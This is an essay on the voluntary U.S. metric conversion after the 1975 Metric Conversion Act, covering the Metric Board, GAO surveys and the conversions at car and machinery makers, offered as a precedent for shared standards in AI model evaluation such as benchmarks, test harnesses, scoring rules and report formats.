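# Voluntary metric conversion in the United States after 1975 as a precedent for shared AI evaluation standards

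## Units, standards and AI evaluations

Most Americans measure in inches, pounds, gallons and miles, known as customary units. Nearly every other country uses the metric system, or SI (the International System of Units), which builds on the metre, the kilogram and the second. *The United States and the Metric System* (1997), a short history from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the United States as the only industrialised country that has not made the metric system its main one. In December 1975, the U.S. Congress passed the *Metric Conversion Act of 1975*, which set a policy of coordinating a voluntary change to metric units and created a board to carry it out. The board had "no compulsory powers", so a firm that preferred inches could keep them. Some industries changed, some never began, and highway builders changed under a federal deadline and then went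 back. Their record bears on who adopts a common standard when no law requires it.

The companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers, now face that question about testing. Each runs AI evaluations, which are procedures for finding out what a model can do or how it behaves, and each publishes a somewhat different selection of results. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, released a draft set of voluntary testing practices. NIST acknowledged in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". How far the metric case can guide the AI one depends on how closely an evaluation resembles a unit of measurement such as the inch.

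### Soft and hard conversion

A unit of measure is a fixed quantity used to express other quantities of the same kind. *Weights and Measures Standards of the United States* (Judson, 1976) distinguishes a unit from the objects that embody it. The American gallon is defined as 231 cubic inches at any temperature, but a metal vessel built to hold one gallon holds exactly that much at only one temperature, because metal expands as it warms. Since a unit is only a definition, anyone can convert a quantity to another unit by multiplying, without changing anything physical. An inch is exactly 25.4 millimetres, so a half-inch bolt is a 12.7-millimetre bolt.

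A manufacturer can restate a product's existing size in metric units, which is called soft conversion, or change the size itself, which is called hard conversion. *Getting a Better Understanding of the Metric System* (1978), a study by GAO, the audit agency of Congress, illustrates the choice with a quart bottle. In a soft conversion, the bottler keeps the same bottle and prints "0.95 litre" on it. In a hard conversion, the bottler replaces it with a one-litre bottle, which holds about 1.06 quarts and probably requires new moulds and crates as well as new labels. The difference matters more for bolts, because nuts and spanners have to fit them. A half-inch bolt relabelled as 12.7 millimetres still fits the same nuts and spanners, but a 12-millimetre bolt does not. As long as machines with both kinds of bolt stay in service, mechanics need two sets of spanners and shops must stock both sizes.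 GAO thought that a lasting dual system of this kind would be "impractical, inefficient, uneconomical, and confusing".

In 1996, Congress wrote the same distinction into law. Its definition of "hard-metric", which appears next to the U.S. Code's *Declaration of policy* on metric use, excludes goods that a maker designs in customary units and then restates in metric ones.

By 1975, U.S. customary weights and measures had already gone through something very like a soft conversion. They had been defined by metric standards since 1893, mostly without Americans knowing it. Congress made metric units lawful in 1866, and the provision survives in the U.S. Code's *Metric system authorized* (2019), under which anyone may use them and no court may hold a contract invalid for being in metres. GAO recounts that the House committee behind the 1866 law expected Congress to fix a date for exclusive metric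 use before long, but Congress never did. In 1875 the United States was one of seventeen nations that signed the Treaty of the Meter, which set up a permanent bureau near Paris to maintain the international standards. In 1893 T. C. Mendenhall, the federal Superintendent of Standard Weights and Measures, announced with the Treasury's approval that his office would take the international metre and kilogram as fundamental and derive the yard and the pound from them, making one yard 3600/3937 of a metre. In the order, which Judson reprints, he wrote that the practical effect on customary measures was "of course, nothing". The National Bureau of Standards, as NIST then was, rounded the yard to 0.9144 metre in 1959, a change of two parts in a million.

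### Engineering standards and test methods

Advocates of metrication in the 1970s hoped for fewer product sizes and easier price comparison. GAO pointed out that conversion would have to be hard to deliver these gains, but it also doubted that they required conversion at all. An industry can reduce its number of sizes in any unit, and American dairies already sold milk in rational customary sizes. If GAO was right, much of the promised benefit came from agreeing on sizes and had little to do with metric units.

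An agreement on sizes is an engineering standard, which is an agreed specification for a product, a process or a test method. It is separate from the unit used to write it down. For a bolt, the unit lets an engineer state the diameter, while the standard settles which diameters manufacturers will make, how closely they space the threads and how strong the steel must be. Two firms can both work in millimetres and still make bolts that do not fit each other's nuts. An American design can also be converted to metric units and remain an American design, and Congress wanted this to happen. One of the duties in the 1975 Act was to encourage keeping American designs in new "metric language standards" if other countries accepted them or they embodied superior technology.

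For AI, the useful part of the Act is its list of what an engineering standard may govern: a "material, product, process, procedure, convention, or test method". A test method for the strength of a bolt specifies how to hold the bolt, how fast to pull it, and what counts as a break. Two laboratories that follow different methods may report different strengths for identical bolts, even if both use the same unit. An AI evaluation is also a test method. It is much more like the bolt test than the inch, so nobody can convert a score on one evaluation into a score on another by multiplying.

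### The parts of an AI evaluation

In one task, an evaluator might give a model faulty software to repair, and a second program would then run tests to see whether the repair works. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. The benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) has 642 coding tasks. The test setup is everything that surrounds the model while it works: the software that runs it (which researchers also call a harness or scaffold), the tools it can use, the prompts, and the limits on time and length.

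The test setup matters a good deal and is easy to overlook. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* ran three open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) on all 642 tasks in three setups. The mini-swe-agent setup gave the model only a command line and killed any command that ran for more than 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, added tools for reading, searching and editing files and set no limit on commands. Testing the code after the last edit roughly doubled the odds of solving a task, so a rule that interrupts slow tests could plausibly lower a model's score. However, the paper also found that how a model divided its time depended on the model and not on the tools.

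A model's published scores can differ widely between setups. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks on the earlier SWE-bench Pro in a standardised setup and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. Some of any such gap may be chance, because a model's score varies between runs in the same setup. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) tried to separate chance from the effect of the setup, or harness. It found that the harness does affect scores for particular pairings of model and harness, in a direction that varies from model to model. This makes it harder to choose one fair setup, since a choice that helps one developer's model may hurt a rival's.

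Even the vocabulary of AI evaluation is unsettled. NAAIMES, an international network for AI measurement whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published guidance in 2026 titled *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It uses "evaluation" for a set of tasks, but notes in a footnote that other people call this a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole activity of testing. The rest of this section uses the second meaning, which is clearer.

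### What developers could agree on

Competing developers could standardise evaluation tasks, how they run them, how they score them or how they report the results, but agreeing on one of these does not mean agreeing on the others.

Common tasks are the most obvious candidate for a shared standard. If two developers use the same 642 problems, a reader at least knows that both models faced the same questions. But published tasks can end up in training data, and NAAIMES notes that a model trained on the questions may score higher than it would on unseen ones. Keeping the questions or answers private reduces this risk, but someone then has to hold them, and rival developers have to trust the holder.

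Running the tasks in a common way is harder to prescribe, because evaluators run them for different purposes. To learn whether a prompt works better for one model than for another, an evaluator should hold the prompts and settings constant. But an evaluator trying to find the most a model can do has to adapt the setup to it, since a prompt that works badly with a model reveals little about its abilities. NAAIMES therefore treats running tests uniformly as a case-by-case decision. It wrote the guidance for simpler tests than those of coding agents, though it expects many of the practices to carry over.

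NAAIMES is stricter about scoring and holds that the criteria and graders should always be the same. Suppose a model tries a task three times and succeeds once. It has solved the task if any success counts, failed if the majority of attempts decides, and earned a third of a point if the attempts are averaged. None of these rules is wrong, but over hundreds of tasks they can produce very different totals from the same work. A total may describe performance on these particular tasks or estimate performance on a wider class of similar ones, and the estimate is more uncertain. NIST has applied a more elaborate statistical method to the results of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks, and found that in many cases the method measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

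Running a model and scoring its work can also interfere with each other. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Pi and OpenCode gave the models one version of Node, a program for running code, while the grader used another. In 13 trials, the model rebuilt a component with the version it was given, and the grader then crashed.

The report is what the developer publishes or keeps on file after an evaluation. NAAIMES calls for evaluators to record, among other things, the model version, the company that served it, the settings, the version of the evaluation code, and whether the model's safeguards were on. A common form for such reports would require the least change from developers, because they could all go on testing as before. It resembles soft conversion, while a common set of tasks in a common setup is nearer to hard conversion. The similarity is limited because a quart bottle relabelled as 0.95 litre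 can be compared with any other bottle, whereas two well-documented scores from different setups are still results of different tests.

### Reasons to change, and degrees of obligation

A switching cost is what a firm or agency pays to move from one standard to another. GAO listed the main costs of metric conversion, including training, hand tools, computer systems and keeping stock in both metric and customary sizes, but estimated the national total only as billions of dollars. An AI developer would instead pay to rewrite test software and rerun older models so that their scores could be compared with new ones.

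The network benefit is the gain from using the same standard as one's customers, suppliers and partners, so it depends on what they do. Imagine a firm with ten partners, all initially on an old standard. Sharing the old standard with a partner is worth 1 to the firm, sharing a new and better one is worth 2, and switching costs 4. If *k* partners have already switched, the firm gets 10 − *k* by staying and 2*k* − 4 by switching, so switching is better once *k* reaches 5. If everyone switches, the firm gets 16, compared with 10 when everyone used the old standard. But a firm that switches alone gets −4, so when adoption is voluntary, each firm may reasonably wait for the others.

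The same arithmetic shows the appeal of a dual system. If the firm keeps both standards at an extra cost of 1, it gets (10 − *k*) + 2*k* − 5. This is better than staying put once three partners have moved, and better than switching completely until nine have. The firm can therefore start using both standards early and continue for a long time. Real firms do not have ten equal partners, and one very large customer can outweigh the rest. GAO counted the decisions of some industrial "giants" to go metric, and the effect on their customers and suppliers, among the reasons people had come to think conversion inevitable.

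Governments can alter this calculation to different degrees. No law obliges anyone to use a voluntary standard, and NIST described voluntary metric conversion as leaving individuals, groups and industries to decide whether and when to convert. Such standards sometimes spread without an official push. According to the US Metric Association (USMA), the American Standards Association adopted the inch of exactly 25.4 millimetres in 1933, twenty-six years before the federal government did. The old inch differed from it by two parts in a million, so almost nobody had to replace anything. CAISI's draft practices are also voluntary, but following them would take much more work than adopting the new inch did.

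A compulsory standard binds everyone within its scope. NIST's *Everyday with Metric* notes that some countries have made metric use mandatory. A conditional standard falls between voluntary and compulsory, because a firm must meet it only if it wants a particular contract or grant. Congress moved partway in this direction in 1988, when it required federal agencies to use metric units in their purchasing and grants, by 1992 where economically feasible. A supplier could still refuse and sell to other customers. The U.S. Code also exempts agencies where metric use is impractical or is likely to cause significant inefficiencies or loss of markets for American firms.

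## The Metric Conversion Act and the US Metric Board, 1971 to 1982

In 1968 Congress asked the Secretary of Commerce to study how the worldwide spread of metric units affected the United States. The Secretary assigned the work to his department's National Bureau of Standards, which held seven public hearings and ran eleven special investigations. The resulting report, *A Metric America: A Decision Whose Time Has Come*, reached Congress in July 1971. The Metric Conversion Act grew out of that study, but Congress left out the deadline and the firm government commitment that the study had called for.

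### The 1971 study and its cost comparison

The National Bureau of Standards found that American use of metric units was already growing slowly, and concluded that the country would probably become mainly metric eventually. It ruled out an abrupt compulsory change and any attempt to persuade other countries to use more inches and pounds. The remaining options were to let each firm decide for itself, with no target date, or to convert the country under a national programme. GAO later observed that the study's main question had shifted from whether to convert to how. It also reported that critics, including former members of the study group and its advisory panel, thought the Bureau was biased in favour of conversion.

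Maurice Stans, the Secretary of Commerce, endorsed the national programme and recommended that Congress set a target date ten years ahead, by which time the country would be "predominantly, though not exclusively, metric". A central body would guide the change, each sector would work out its own timetable, and schools would begin teaching metric units early. Every firm and agency would pay for its own conversion, on the principle that costs should "lie where they fall".

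The case for a plan rested largely on a comparison of costs. The Bureau could not produce a single profit-and-loss figure for the country, because few of the organisations it asked could supply estimates and many of the benefits had no price. It had more data on manufacturing, where 126 firms sent in estimates, mainly firms whose products were sensitive to measurement. One way of scaling these estimates up to all manufacturing gave about $25 billion. The survey team thought this too high, partly because it had picked firms likely to face unusual costs, and judged that the true figure probably lay between $6.2 billion and $14.3 billion. The Bureau made the comparison for one-off costs of $10 billion, $25 billion and $40 billion.

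The Bureau assumed that the one-off cost of conversion would be the same with or without a plan, but would be spread over ten years with a plan and fifty without one. It called the fifty years arbitrary, though roughly what the pace of change at the time implied. Manufacturers would also spend $0.5 billion a year to be able to make standard parts and materials in both systems until the transition ended, and would start to benefit only after that. About a quarter of the firms expected savings that would repay their costs in 12 to 15 years, so the Bureau assumed that manufacturing would save a quarter of the one-off cost over 15 years. It added $1 billion a year for an improved balance of trade. These assumptions give the following results, with years counted from the start of the change.

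| One-off cost | Total cost with a plan | Total cost without a plan | Costs recovered with a plan | Costs recovered without a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $15 billion | $35 billion | year 23 | year 80 |
| $25 billion | $30 billion | $50 billion | year 31 | year 85 |
| $40 billion | $45 billion | $65 billion | year 37 | year 89 |

The two totals differ by $20 billion in every row because the unplanned course involves forty more years of dual production at $0.5 billion a year. The plan also brings the benefits forward by forty years. The Bureau pointed out that the choice of fifty years did not matter much, since the plan would come out ahead of any transition longer than ten years. It also chose assumptions that favored the unplanned course where it could. For example, it assumed that firms converting without coordination would pay no more each year for dual production than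 firms following a plan, although reducing that cost was a main purpose of planning.

The comparison counts future dollars at full value, which biases it against drifting, since drifting postpones most of the spending. At a discount rate of 7 per cent a year, the plan is still cheaper than drifting if its one-off cost is $10 billion or $25 billion, but not if it is $40 billion. The trade benefit is also doubtful. It makes up $1 billion of the roughly $1.17 billion a year that manufacturers would gain in the cheapest case, and the Bureau derived it from the forecasts of exporters and importers. When GAO surveyed the largest industrial companies a few years later, over 80 per cent expected no significant change in exports or imports. Without the trade benefit, the plan in the cheapest case would take 90 years of savings to pay for itself, although it would still cost less than drifting.

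A more basic limitation is that both courses end with the United States becoming metric. The Bureau did not estimate the cost of keeping customary units because it did not expect the country to keep them. Its fifty-year period ended in 2021, and the United States was still not mainly metric.

### What Congress enacted in 1975

In 1972 the Senate passed a bill to make the country mainly metric within ten years, but the House did not act on it. Several more proposals failed before Congress dropped the ten-year provision in 1975, and President Gerald Ford signed the Metric Conversion Act that December. In it, Congress declared a policy "to coordinate and plan the increasing use of the metric system" but set no deadline.

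Congress kept the idea of a central body, the United States Metric Board. The president appointed its 17 members with the Senate's consent, and all but the chairman represented particular interests. Organised labour and small business had two seats each. Engineers, scientists, manufacturers, commerce, state and local government, the construction industry, standards bodies and educators had one each, and four members at large represented consumers and anyone else the president thought suitable. For most seats, the president chose from candidates recommended by the interested organisations.

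The U.S. Congress gave the Board the job of planning and coordinating metric conversion and educating the public about it. An industry could form a group under the Board's auspices, work out how it would convert, and suggest specific metric sizes. The Board would then publicise the proposal, let others comment and, if it wished, hold hearings. Its other duties included urging standards organisations to rewrite their engineering standards in metric units, teaching the public those units through newspapers and television, studying the effects on workers, consumers and small firms, and sending Congress an annual report, which could recommend new laws. The Board had no compulsory powers of its own, so an industry could decline to propose a programme or drop one it had agreed to. Congress offered no money to help firms convert and did not settle who should bear the cost.

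Britain's Metrication Board, which began work a few years before the US board, was also purely advisory, but the British government had confirmed 1975 as its target date for conversion. GAO explained that in the other converting countries, a "voluntary" change meant that each sector agreed how and when it would convert after the government had decided that the country would. The British commitment still had limits. Parliament approved orders ending the use of imperial quantities for some packaged foods, but in 1978 public opposition stopped similar orders for loose fruit and vegetables, hardware and floor coverings.

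Congress made metric the preferred system of the United States only in 1988, when it amended the 1975 Act, though this is commonly and wrongly attributed to the original Act. Eight days after signing the original Act, Ford was already writing to the American National Metric Council, a private body that coordinated conversion in industry, that it set a national policy of "converting to the metric system". GAO rejected this reading. It held that Congress had chosen neither system, and that the voluntary decisions of those affected would determine which one predominated.

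GAO was right that Congress had made no commitment to convert, since Congress had taken the ten-year goal out of the bill. GAO's claim that the Act was neutral is harder to accept, because the Act set a policy of planning the "increasing use" of the metric system. Congress also told the Board to encourage metric engineering standards "as rapidly as practicable", and one clause refers to "the United States conversion" as though it were going to happen. The Act therefore favored metric units but gave the Board no authority to make anyone adopt them.

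### What people thought the law required

The Senate did not confirm the Board's members until the first half of 1978, more than two years after the Act. They had met several times, but the Board was not fully at work when GAO issued its report that October. Meanwhile, others acted on their own understanding of the policy. The Federal Highway Administration announced in 1977 that road signs would change to metric, then withdrew the plan after an outcry from Congress and the public. Thirteen states had set 1980 as the deadline for their schools to teach mainly in metric units.

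GAO surveyed businesses and the public about metric conversion. It sent questionnaires to 400 small businesses drawn at random from a list supplied by the National Small Business Association, and to 1,000 from a list it bought from a commercial firm. About 84 per cent of the first group and 72 per cent of the second replied. It also wrote to the Fortune 500, the 500 largest American industrial companies, of which about 83 per cent replied, and to 400 building and construction associations. For the general public, it hired the Opinion Research Corporation, which interviewed 2,109 adults in their homes in July and August 1977. The firm reached only 42 per cent of the people it had tried to interview, and weighted the answers to compensate.

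Forty-two per cent of the small businesses, 30 per cent of the construction associations and 13 per cent of the large companies believed that conversion was mandatory. In the public poll, 23 per cent thought Congress had passed a law requiring the country to convert in the near future, 27 per cent thought it had passed no law on the subject, 2 per cent thought it had prohibited conversion, and 30 per cent did not know. Eighteen per cent chose what the pollsters counted as the right answer, that Congress had passed a law encouraging voluntary conversion. GAO reported that fewer than 20 per cent knew the national policy.

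If the law favoured neither system, as GAO insisted, then the poll's right answer, a law "encouraging" conversion, was not quite right either. Some of the ignorance that GAO found probably reflected a policy that its own staff described in two ways. The highway announcement, which came shortly before the poll, may also have affected the results. GAO thought it might help explain why more people named the federal government than any other group as the main force behind metric use.

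The poll also suggested that the Board would have to teach the public a good deal about metric units. Half of those interviewed could not correctly answer any of four questions about the size of a litre, a metre, 500 grams and 20 degrees Celsius, and only 4 per cent got all four right. Conversion was opposed by 58 per cent and favoured by 28 per cent, though support was much stronger among college graduates, at 55 per cent. Even among respondents in executive, professional or managerial occupations, 32 per cent thought that Congress had made conversion compulsory, and GAO worried that people in such jobs might start converting their organisations solely because of this mistake.

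### The inevitability syndrome

GAO called a wider version of the same worry the "inevitability syndrome." Many managers knew that no law required them to convert but thought everyone eventually would. GAO argued that if enough of them acted on this belief, they would make it true.

The argument fits the earlier example of a firm with ten equal partners, which gains by switching once five of them have switched. A firm that must decide before seeing what the others do has to guess how many will switch. If all the firms expect at least five of their partners to switch, they all switch, and if they all expect fewer, none of them do. Their guess proves correct in both cases. Firms' beliefs about one another can therefore determine the outcome, even when the costs and benefits are the same.

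Among the Fortune 500 companies that responded to GAO, 86 per cent thought conversion inevitable for their industry and 76 per cent supported it for the country, but they were divided on whether the advantages outweighed the disadvantages for their own firms. Only 10 per cent saw themselves as leaders in the change, while 55 per cent said they were meeting their customers' demands and 26 per cent said they were following the lead of others. The contrast was sharper in the food industry. Of the 47 food companies that gave usable answers, 54 per cent expected the disadvantages to outweigh the advantages for themselves, but 60 per cent expected the advantages to be greater for the country, and almost 80 per cent thought their industry would convert anyway. Some gave the creation of the Metric Board as a reason, because they had watched Canada set up a board and then a series of timetables and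 expected the United States to do the same.

GAO found that most of the multinationals that had decided to convert did so in the early 1970s, when Congress seemed about to pass the ten-year bill. They had prepared for a law that Congress never passed, and their orders then put pressure on firms that had not planned to convert.

Of the 174 large companies that called conversion definitely inevitable, 96 per cent supported it. The surveys cannot show whether expecting conversion led companies to support it or supporting it led them to expect it. Companies were also doing much less to convert than their expectations would suggest. Although 42 per cent of the large companies had appointed a metric coordinator or committee, 66 per cent had no plans to budget money for conversion. For products they made in the United States, 75 per cent wrote their engineering drawings in customary units and only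 2 per cent wrote them in metric units alone.

GAO also partly treated conversion as inevitable. It wrote that there was too little evidence to say whether it was, but that on current trends the country appeared likely to become mainly metric eventually.

### The Metric Board's objections

In August 1978, a committee that the Metric Board had set up for the purpose sent comments on a draft of the report. The committee praised the detailed information on individual industries but accused GAO of distorting it in the summary. GAO answered that it had asked for examples and the committee had supplied none. One Board member also wrote to GAO disagreeing with the committee, so the Board was publicly divided before it was fully operating.

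The committee and GAO disagreed most sharply about the inevitability syndrome. According to the committee, leaders in industry, labour and government were responding sensibly to the fact that the United States was the only major country that had not converted, and their view needed no correction. GAO replied that its questionnaires and interviews supported its explanation, that it knew of no major international union that had endorsed conversion, and that very few large companies considered units of measurement an important obstacle to trade. The committee had a fair point, since a supplier whose biggest customer has gone metric is not mistaken about the pressure to convert. GAO had better evidence on the narrower point that, for most firms, the pressure came from other American firms and seldom from foreign buyers.

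The committee objected that firms would pay for conversion once but benefit indefinitely, and that GAO had not shown that conversion would be "enormously expensive". GAO replied that it had listed high expense only as a common claim against conversion. Citing its study of the drinks industry, it added that a consumer who pays more for a product in its new metric size pays the extra with every purchase.

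The committee also quoted Ford's letter as proof that the country had a national policy of conversion. GAO replied that the intent of a law comes from Congress, not from a White House letter, and that a Metric Board quoting such letters would add to the public's confusion. The committee had also written that Congress supported voluntary conversion to a "predominantly" metric system. The Board later said that it had used "predominantly" inadvertently and asked GAO to delete it. The word mattered because Congress had removed the goal of a predominantly metric country from the bill.

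GAO recommended that the Board tell Americans that conversion was strictly voluntary, and that it neither advocate nor discourage the use of either system. It also asked the Board to involve all affected parties in any decision to convert and to hold public hearings on plans that would affect the general public. This advice was hard to reconcile with the Board's statutory duties to promote metric engineering standards and metric teaching in schools, which it could hardly carry out without looking like an advocate. But if the Board appeared neutral, it had little to offer an industry that was waiting for someone else to convert first.

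### Closure and final findings

The members continued to dispute whether the Board should encourage conversion or merely help those who had already chosen it. Congress had given seats to interests that wanted different things, which probably made agreement harder. In GAO's survey, more small businesses opposed conversion than supported it, while large companies mostly favoured it. In 1979 the Board passed a resolution on its role. Two years later it reported to Congress that it lacked the clear mandate it needed to bring about national conversion. Under the Act, the Board was to end when Congress declared by law that its mission was complete, but it closed in the autumn of 1982 without such a declaration.

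NIST's short history of the metric system in the United States attributes the closure to the Board's apparent ineffectiveness and to an effort to reduce federal spending. The saving cannot have been large, as the Board had asked for only $1.8 million for its first full year. Frank Mankiewicz, a former press secretary to Robert Kennedy and a former president of National Public Radio, gave another account in *The Washington Post* in 2006. He had written a newspaper column making fun of the metric campaign some years before the closure. In 1981 he sent it to his friend Lyn Nofziger, an adviser to President Ronald Reagan, and reminded him that the government still had a metric board. Nofziger later told him that he had persuaded the president to abolish it.

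Mankiewicz's account is weak evidence that the column decided the matter, because he was writing a tribute to a friend who had just died and had not heard the conversation with the president himself. His account is also compatible with the budget explanation, since an administration looking for cuts would not have needed much persuading about a small agency that had just told Congress it had no clear mandate. Either way, the Board had few defenders. Most of the public opposed conversion, and companies that wanted to convert could do so without the Board, as car makers and wine producers already had.

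The Board's final findings included that the costs of conversion had not been excessive. This agrees with GAO's 1978 observation that firms usually overestimated the cost at first. Managers tended to assume that they would have to replace machines and stocks outright, and the estimates fell once they told each department to absorb the expense in its own budget. But most of the firms that had converted by 1982 had chosen to, or had a large customer to satisfy, and many of them presumably expected the change to be affordable. Their experience is weaker evidence of what conversion would have cost the builders, small shops and state governments that had not converted.

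The Board also found that a dual system caused widespread confusion. The National Bureau of Standards had warned in 1971 that without a plan the country would face decades of dual inventories, dual tools and dual teaching. GAO disagreed with the Bureau about much else, but it also disliked the idea of a dual system. Congress left the 1975 Act in force after the Board closed, so the policy of planning the increasing use of metric units remained without the body that was supposed to do the planning.

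## Car and machinery makers

General Motors announced in 1973 that it would design its new products in metric units, two years before Congress passed the Metric Conversion Act. Ford and Caterpillar Tractor, which makes earthmoving machines, had already begun converting. No law required these companies to convert and no public body coordinated them, but they had factories abroad and enough purchasing power to get their suppliers to convert too.

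### The decision to convert

In 1967, GM still thought conversion too costly. It changed its mind as car manufacturing became more international, according to USMA's *Going Metric Pays Off*, a collection of company accounts. A company that designs in inches and builds in metric countries has to redraw its parts for the foreign plants, which takes engineers' time and introduces errors. GM's 1973 decision to convert led to the mostly metric Chevette. According to Jalopnik's *When Did US Automakers Switch To Metric Bolts?*, GM took 18 months to rework the design, which it also sold in Europe as the Vauxhall Chevette, for American buyers.

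Ford announced a metric engine for its Pinto in 1971, with parts compatible with those of the four-cylinder engines that its British and German companies made. According to the U.S. Metric Board's *Metric Usage Study*, Caterpillar's chairman, William Blackie, read in the *Wall Street Journal* in July 1971 that the Secretary of Commerce wanted a ten-year national conversion. He sent the article to the company's president and asked him to consider starting to convert the American plants immediately. By November the company had decided to do so.

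Louis Strang, Caterpillar's supervisor of basic standards, told the Board that the company had done no real cost study because "everyone agreed the conversion was inevitable". GAO thought the carmakers' decision also rested more on that belief than on a definite comparison of costs and benefits. The companies were wrong about the country as a whole, but the mistake cost them little, because much of the gain they expected came from using one system in their own plants around the world, which did not depend on the rest of the country converting. A supplier with no plants abroad had much less to gain if the rest of the country stayed with inches.

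### Converting part by part

GM's plan applied to new products, including those already in development, but not to service parts already in production. The company would coordinate with suppliers as needed and buy some machines that could measure in both systems. To keep costs down, it converted a part or machine only when it was due for replacement, so much of the expense was money it would have spent anyway.

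Jalopnik quotes a December 1975 *New York Times* report that GM sent its 47,000 suppliers letters announcing the change to metric. GAO gives about the same number, and USMA gives 40,000. Six months after the letters, GM met with 600 nut and bolt makers to go through the screw threads it had chosen. The letters alone would not have been enough, because a bolt maker needs the engineering standard as well as the unit.

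A GM official told GAO that only a quarter of the company's machine tools needed converting, because half did not depend on a system of measurement and another quarter would be replaced by metric machines as they became obsolete. Some divisions kept their inch tooling because they recognised that it could make metric parts. Others ordered metric tooling immediately and at first paid extra or waited a long time for it. Paperwork could take longer to convert than machinery. The Chevrolet and Pontiac divisions estimated that two or three people would need one or two years to convert part of their computerised spring calculations. According to USMA, only 10 to 15 per cent of employees needed training, and an hour was sometimes enough. In *General Motors Goes Metric*, Baugh, Janis and Stewart (1977) called the process "a series of non-events" and judged it efficient and fairly cheap.

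Carmakers were more worried about federal test rules. Regulators required crash tests at 30 miles per hour, which is 48.3 kilometres per hour, and industry officials feared that someone would round this to 50. Crash energy rises with the square of speed, so rounding would have added about 7 per cent and made the test stricter, even if nobody intended that. GAO reported that manufacturers might have had to re-engineer their vehicles to pass.

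### What the companies saved

Companies that converted to metric reported using far fewer sizes. USMA took most of its figures from published articles and metric newsletters, and NIST's *Metrication Case Studies* gives several of the same figures. The Deere figure comes from Gerald Underwood, the tractor maker's former head of standards, in the Los Angeles Times' *Going Metric* (1988).

| Company and item | Sizes before | Sizes after | Reported by |
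|---|---|---|---|
| GM, fan belts | over 900 | under 100 | USMA, NIST |
| Caterpillar, sheet and plate steel | 74 | 34 | USMA, NIST |
| Caterpillar, sheet and plate steel | 70 | 43 | U.S. Metric Board |
| Caterpillar, steel bars | over 500 | under 200 | USMA, NIST |
| Deere, screws | about 70 | 12 to 15 | Los Angeles Times |
| Ingersoll-Rand, one range of fasteners | 32 | 10 | USMA |

USMA also reports that metric wire sizes saved one GM division more than $1.6 million a year, which exceeded the whole company's annual spending on conversion. It puts Caterpillar's annual saving at $900,000 to $1 million.

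These numbers appear to come from the companies, and neither USMA nor NIST cites an outside audit. GM's claim to have saved more than it spent is especially hard to check. In 1978 the carmakers told GAO that they did not know what their total conversion costs would be. Louis Sokol, a past president of USMA, later said that GM had found tracking the costs of conversion more expensive than converting. If so, GM probably never had a complete cost figure to compare with its savings.

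The accounts of Caterpillar's steel also disagree. The two counts of sizes may refer to different dates, and either shows a substantial cut. NIST's statement that the company's metal costs fell by 54 per cent is probably a misreading of USMA's ambiguous phrase "a 54% saving", which seems to mean the drop in the number of sizes from 74 to 34. Caterpillar had sales of more than $7 billion a year in the late 1970s, so a saving of $1 million, about one and a half cents on every $100 of sales, could not have been half of its steel bill.

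GAO doubted that companies needed metric units to reduce the number of sizes, and it was clearly right about fan belts, since GM could have stocked a hundred sizes in inches. Caterpillar officials conceded to the Metric Board that they might have made the same reductions in steel sizes without converting. Caterpillar had also introduced a computer program at the same time to choose sheet sizes that left less waste, so only part of the saving on steel came from having fewer sizes.

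The companies would reply that they had not made these cuts while working in inches. USMA's *General Guidance to Companies Involved in Going Metric* (2015) notes that designers tend to make a slightly different part when one already in stock would do, and each such part adds to the inventory. Conversion gave engineers a reason to review sizes that nobody had questioned for years. This is a fair argument for using conversion to cut variety, though it would apply equally to any other thorough review of the parts list. None of these accounts describes a company that cut its sizes without converting, so they don't show how much conversion itself contributed. The saving that did depend on units came from no longer having to redo drawings for foreign plants, so only companies with foreign plants could benefit.

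### Suppliers and their customers

In March 1973 the steelmakers' trade association, the American Iron and Steel Institute, told Congress that conversion would cost the industry more than $2 billion over ten years and bring little benefit, because over 95 per cent of its products were sold in the United States and Canada. By November 1974 several major customers had announced metric plans, and the Institute reversed its position, telling a House subcommittee that these announcements, more than any other fact, made the metric system inevitable. By 1988 the industry said the actual cost had been "nothing close" to its estimate. Customers could also keep a supplier from converting. GAO learned that a major British aerospace company had decided not to convert, citing pressure from the airlines.

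Smaller firms gave similar reasons. The U.S. Metric Board's *Metric Issues for Small Business* (1981) summarises a 1980 survey that sent questionnaires to 2,500 randomly chosen firms in manufacturing, construction, transport, and wholesale and retail trade. About 500 could not be found, and 1,097 of the rest gave usable answers. Roughly a quarter used metric measurements in some of their work. Among those that had converted, 29 per cent cited compliance with their industry and 24 per cent cited customer interest. Among those that refused, 56 per cent cited a lack of customer interest. Only 2 per cent of the firms thinking about converting mentioned foreign trade, which had been prominent in the national case for the metric system.

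The Board then wanted detailed accounts of small firms that had invested heavily in conversion, and hired two researchers to find some. Hitchcock and Coates (1981), in *The Search for Small Businesses with Investments in Metric Production*, contacted 1,161 companies, of which 868 were small. They had planned to count investments of $50,000 or more as substantial, but had to lower the threshold to $10,000, and even then found only seven small firms above it. Of the small firms, some 257 made products to metric dimensions, and many of these had spent around $1,000. They had usually converted because a large customer asked.

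Most of these suppliers had not changed how they worked. A typical shop received a metric drawing, converted the dimensions to inches and made the part on its existing machines. Many large buyers put conversion factors on their drawings, and some bought the mould or casting and lent it to the supplier. The buyer got a part that would fit other metric parts, from a factory that still measured in inches. Hitchcock and Coates called this capability widespread but shallow, and doubted that it could meet a sudden large increase in demand.

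The researchers had searched where metric work was most likely, mainly among manufacturers in Pennsylvania and Maryland, so their figure of 30 per cent does not describe small business as a whole. Their evidence on motive is stronger. They had planned to avoid firms that converted for one large customer, but relaxed the rule when they found how much of the conversion happened this way. In the next phase, *The consequences of metric conversion for small manufacturers* (Hitchcock and Coates, 1982) examined the suppliers of a General Electric department, two Ford product lines and three divisions of Ingersoll-Rand.

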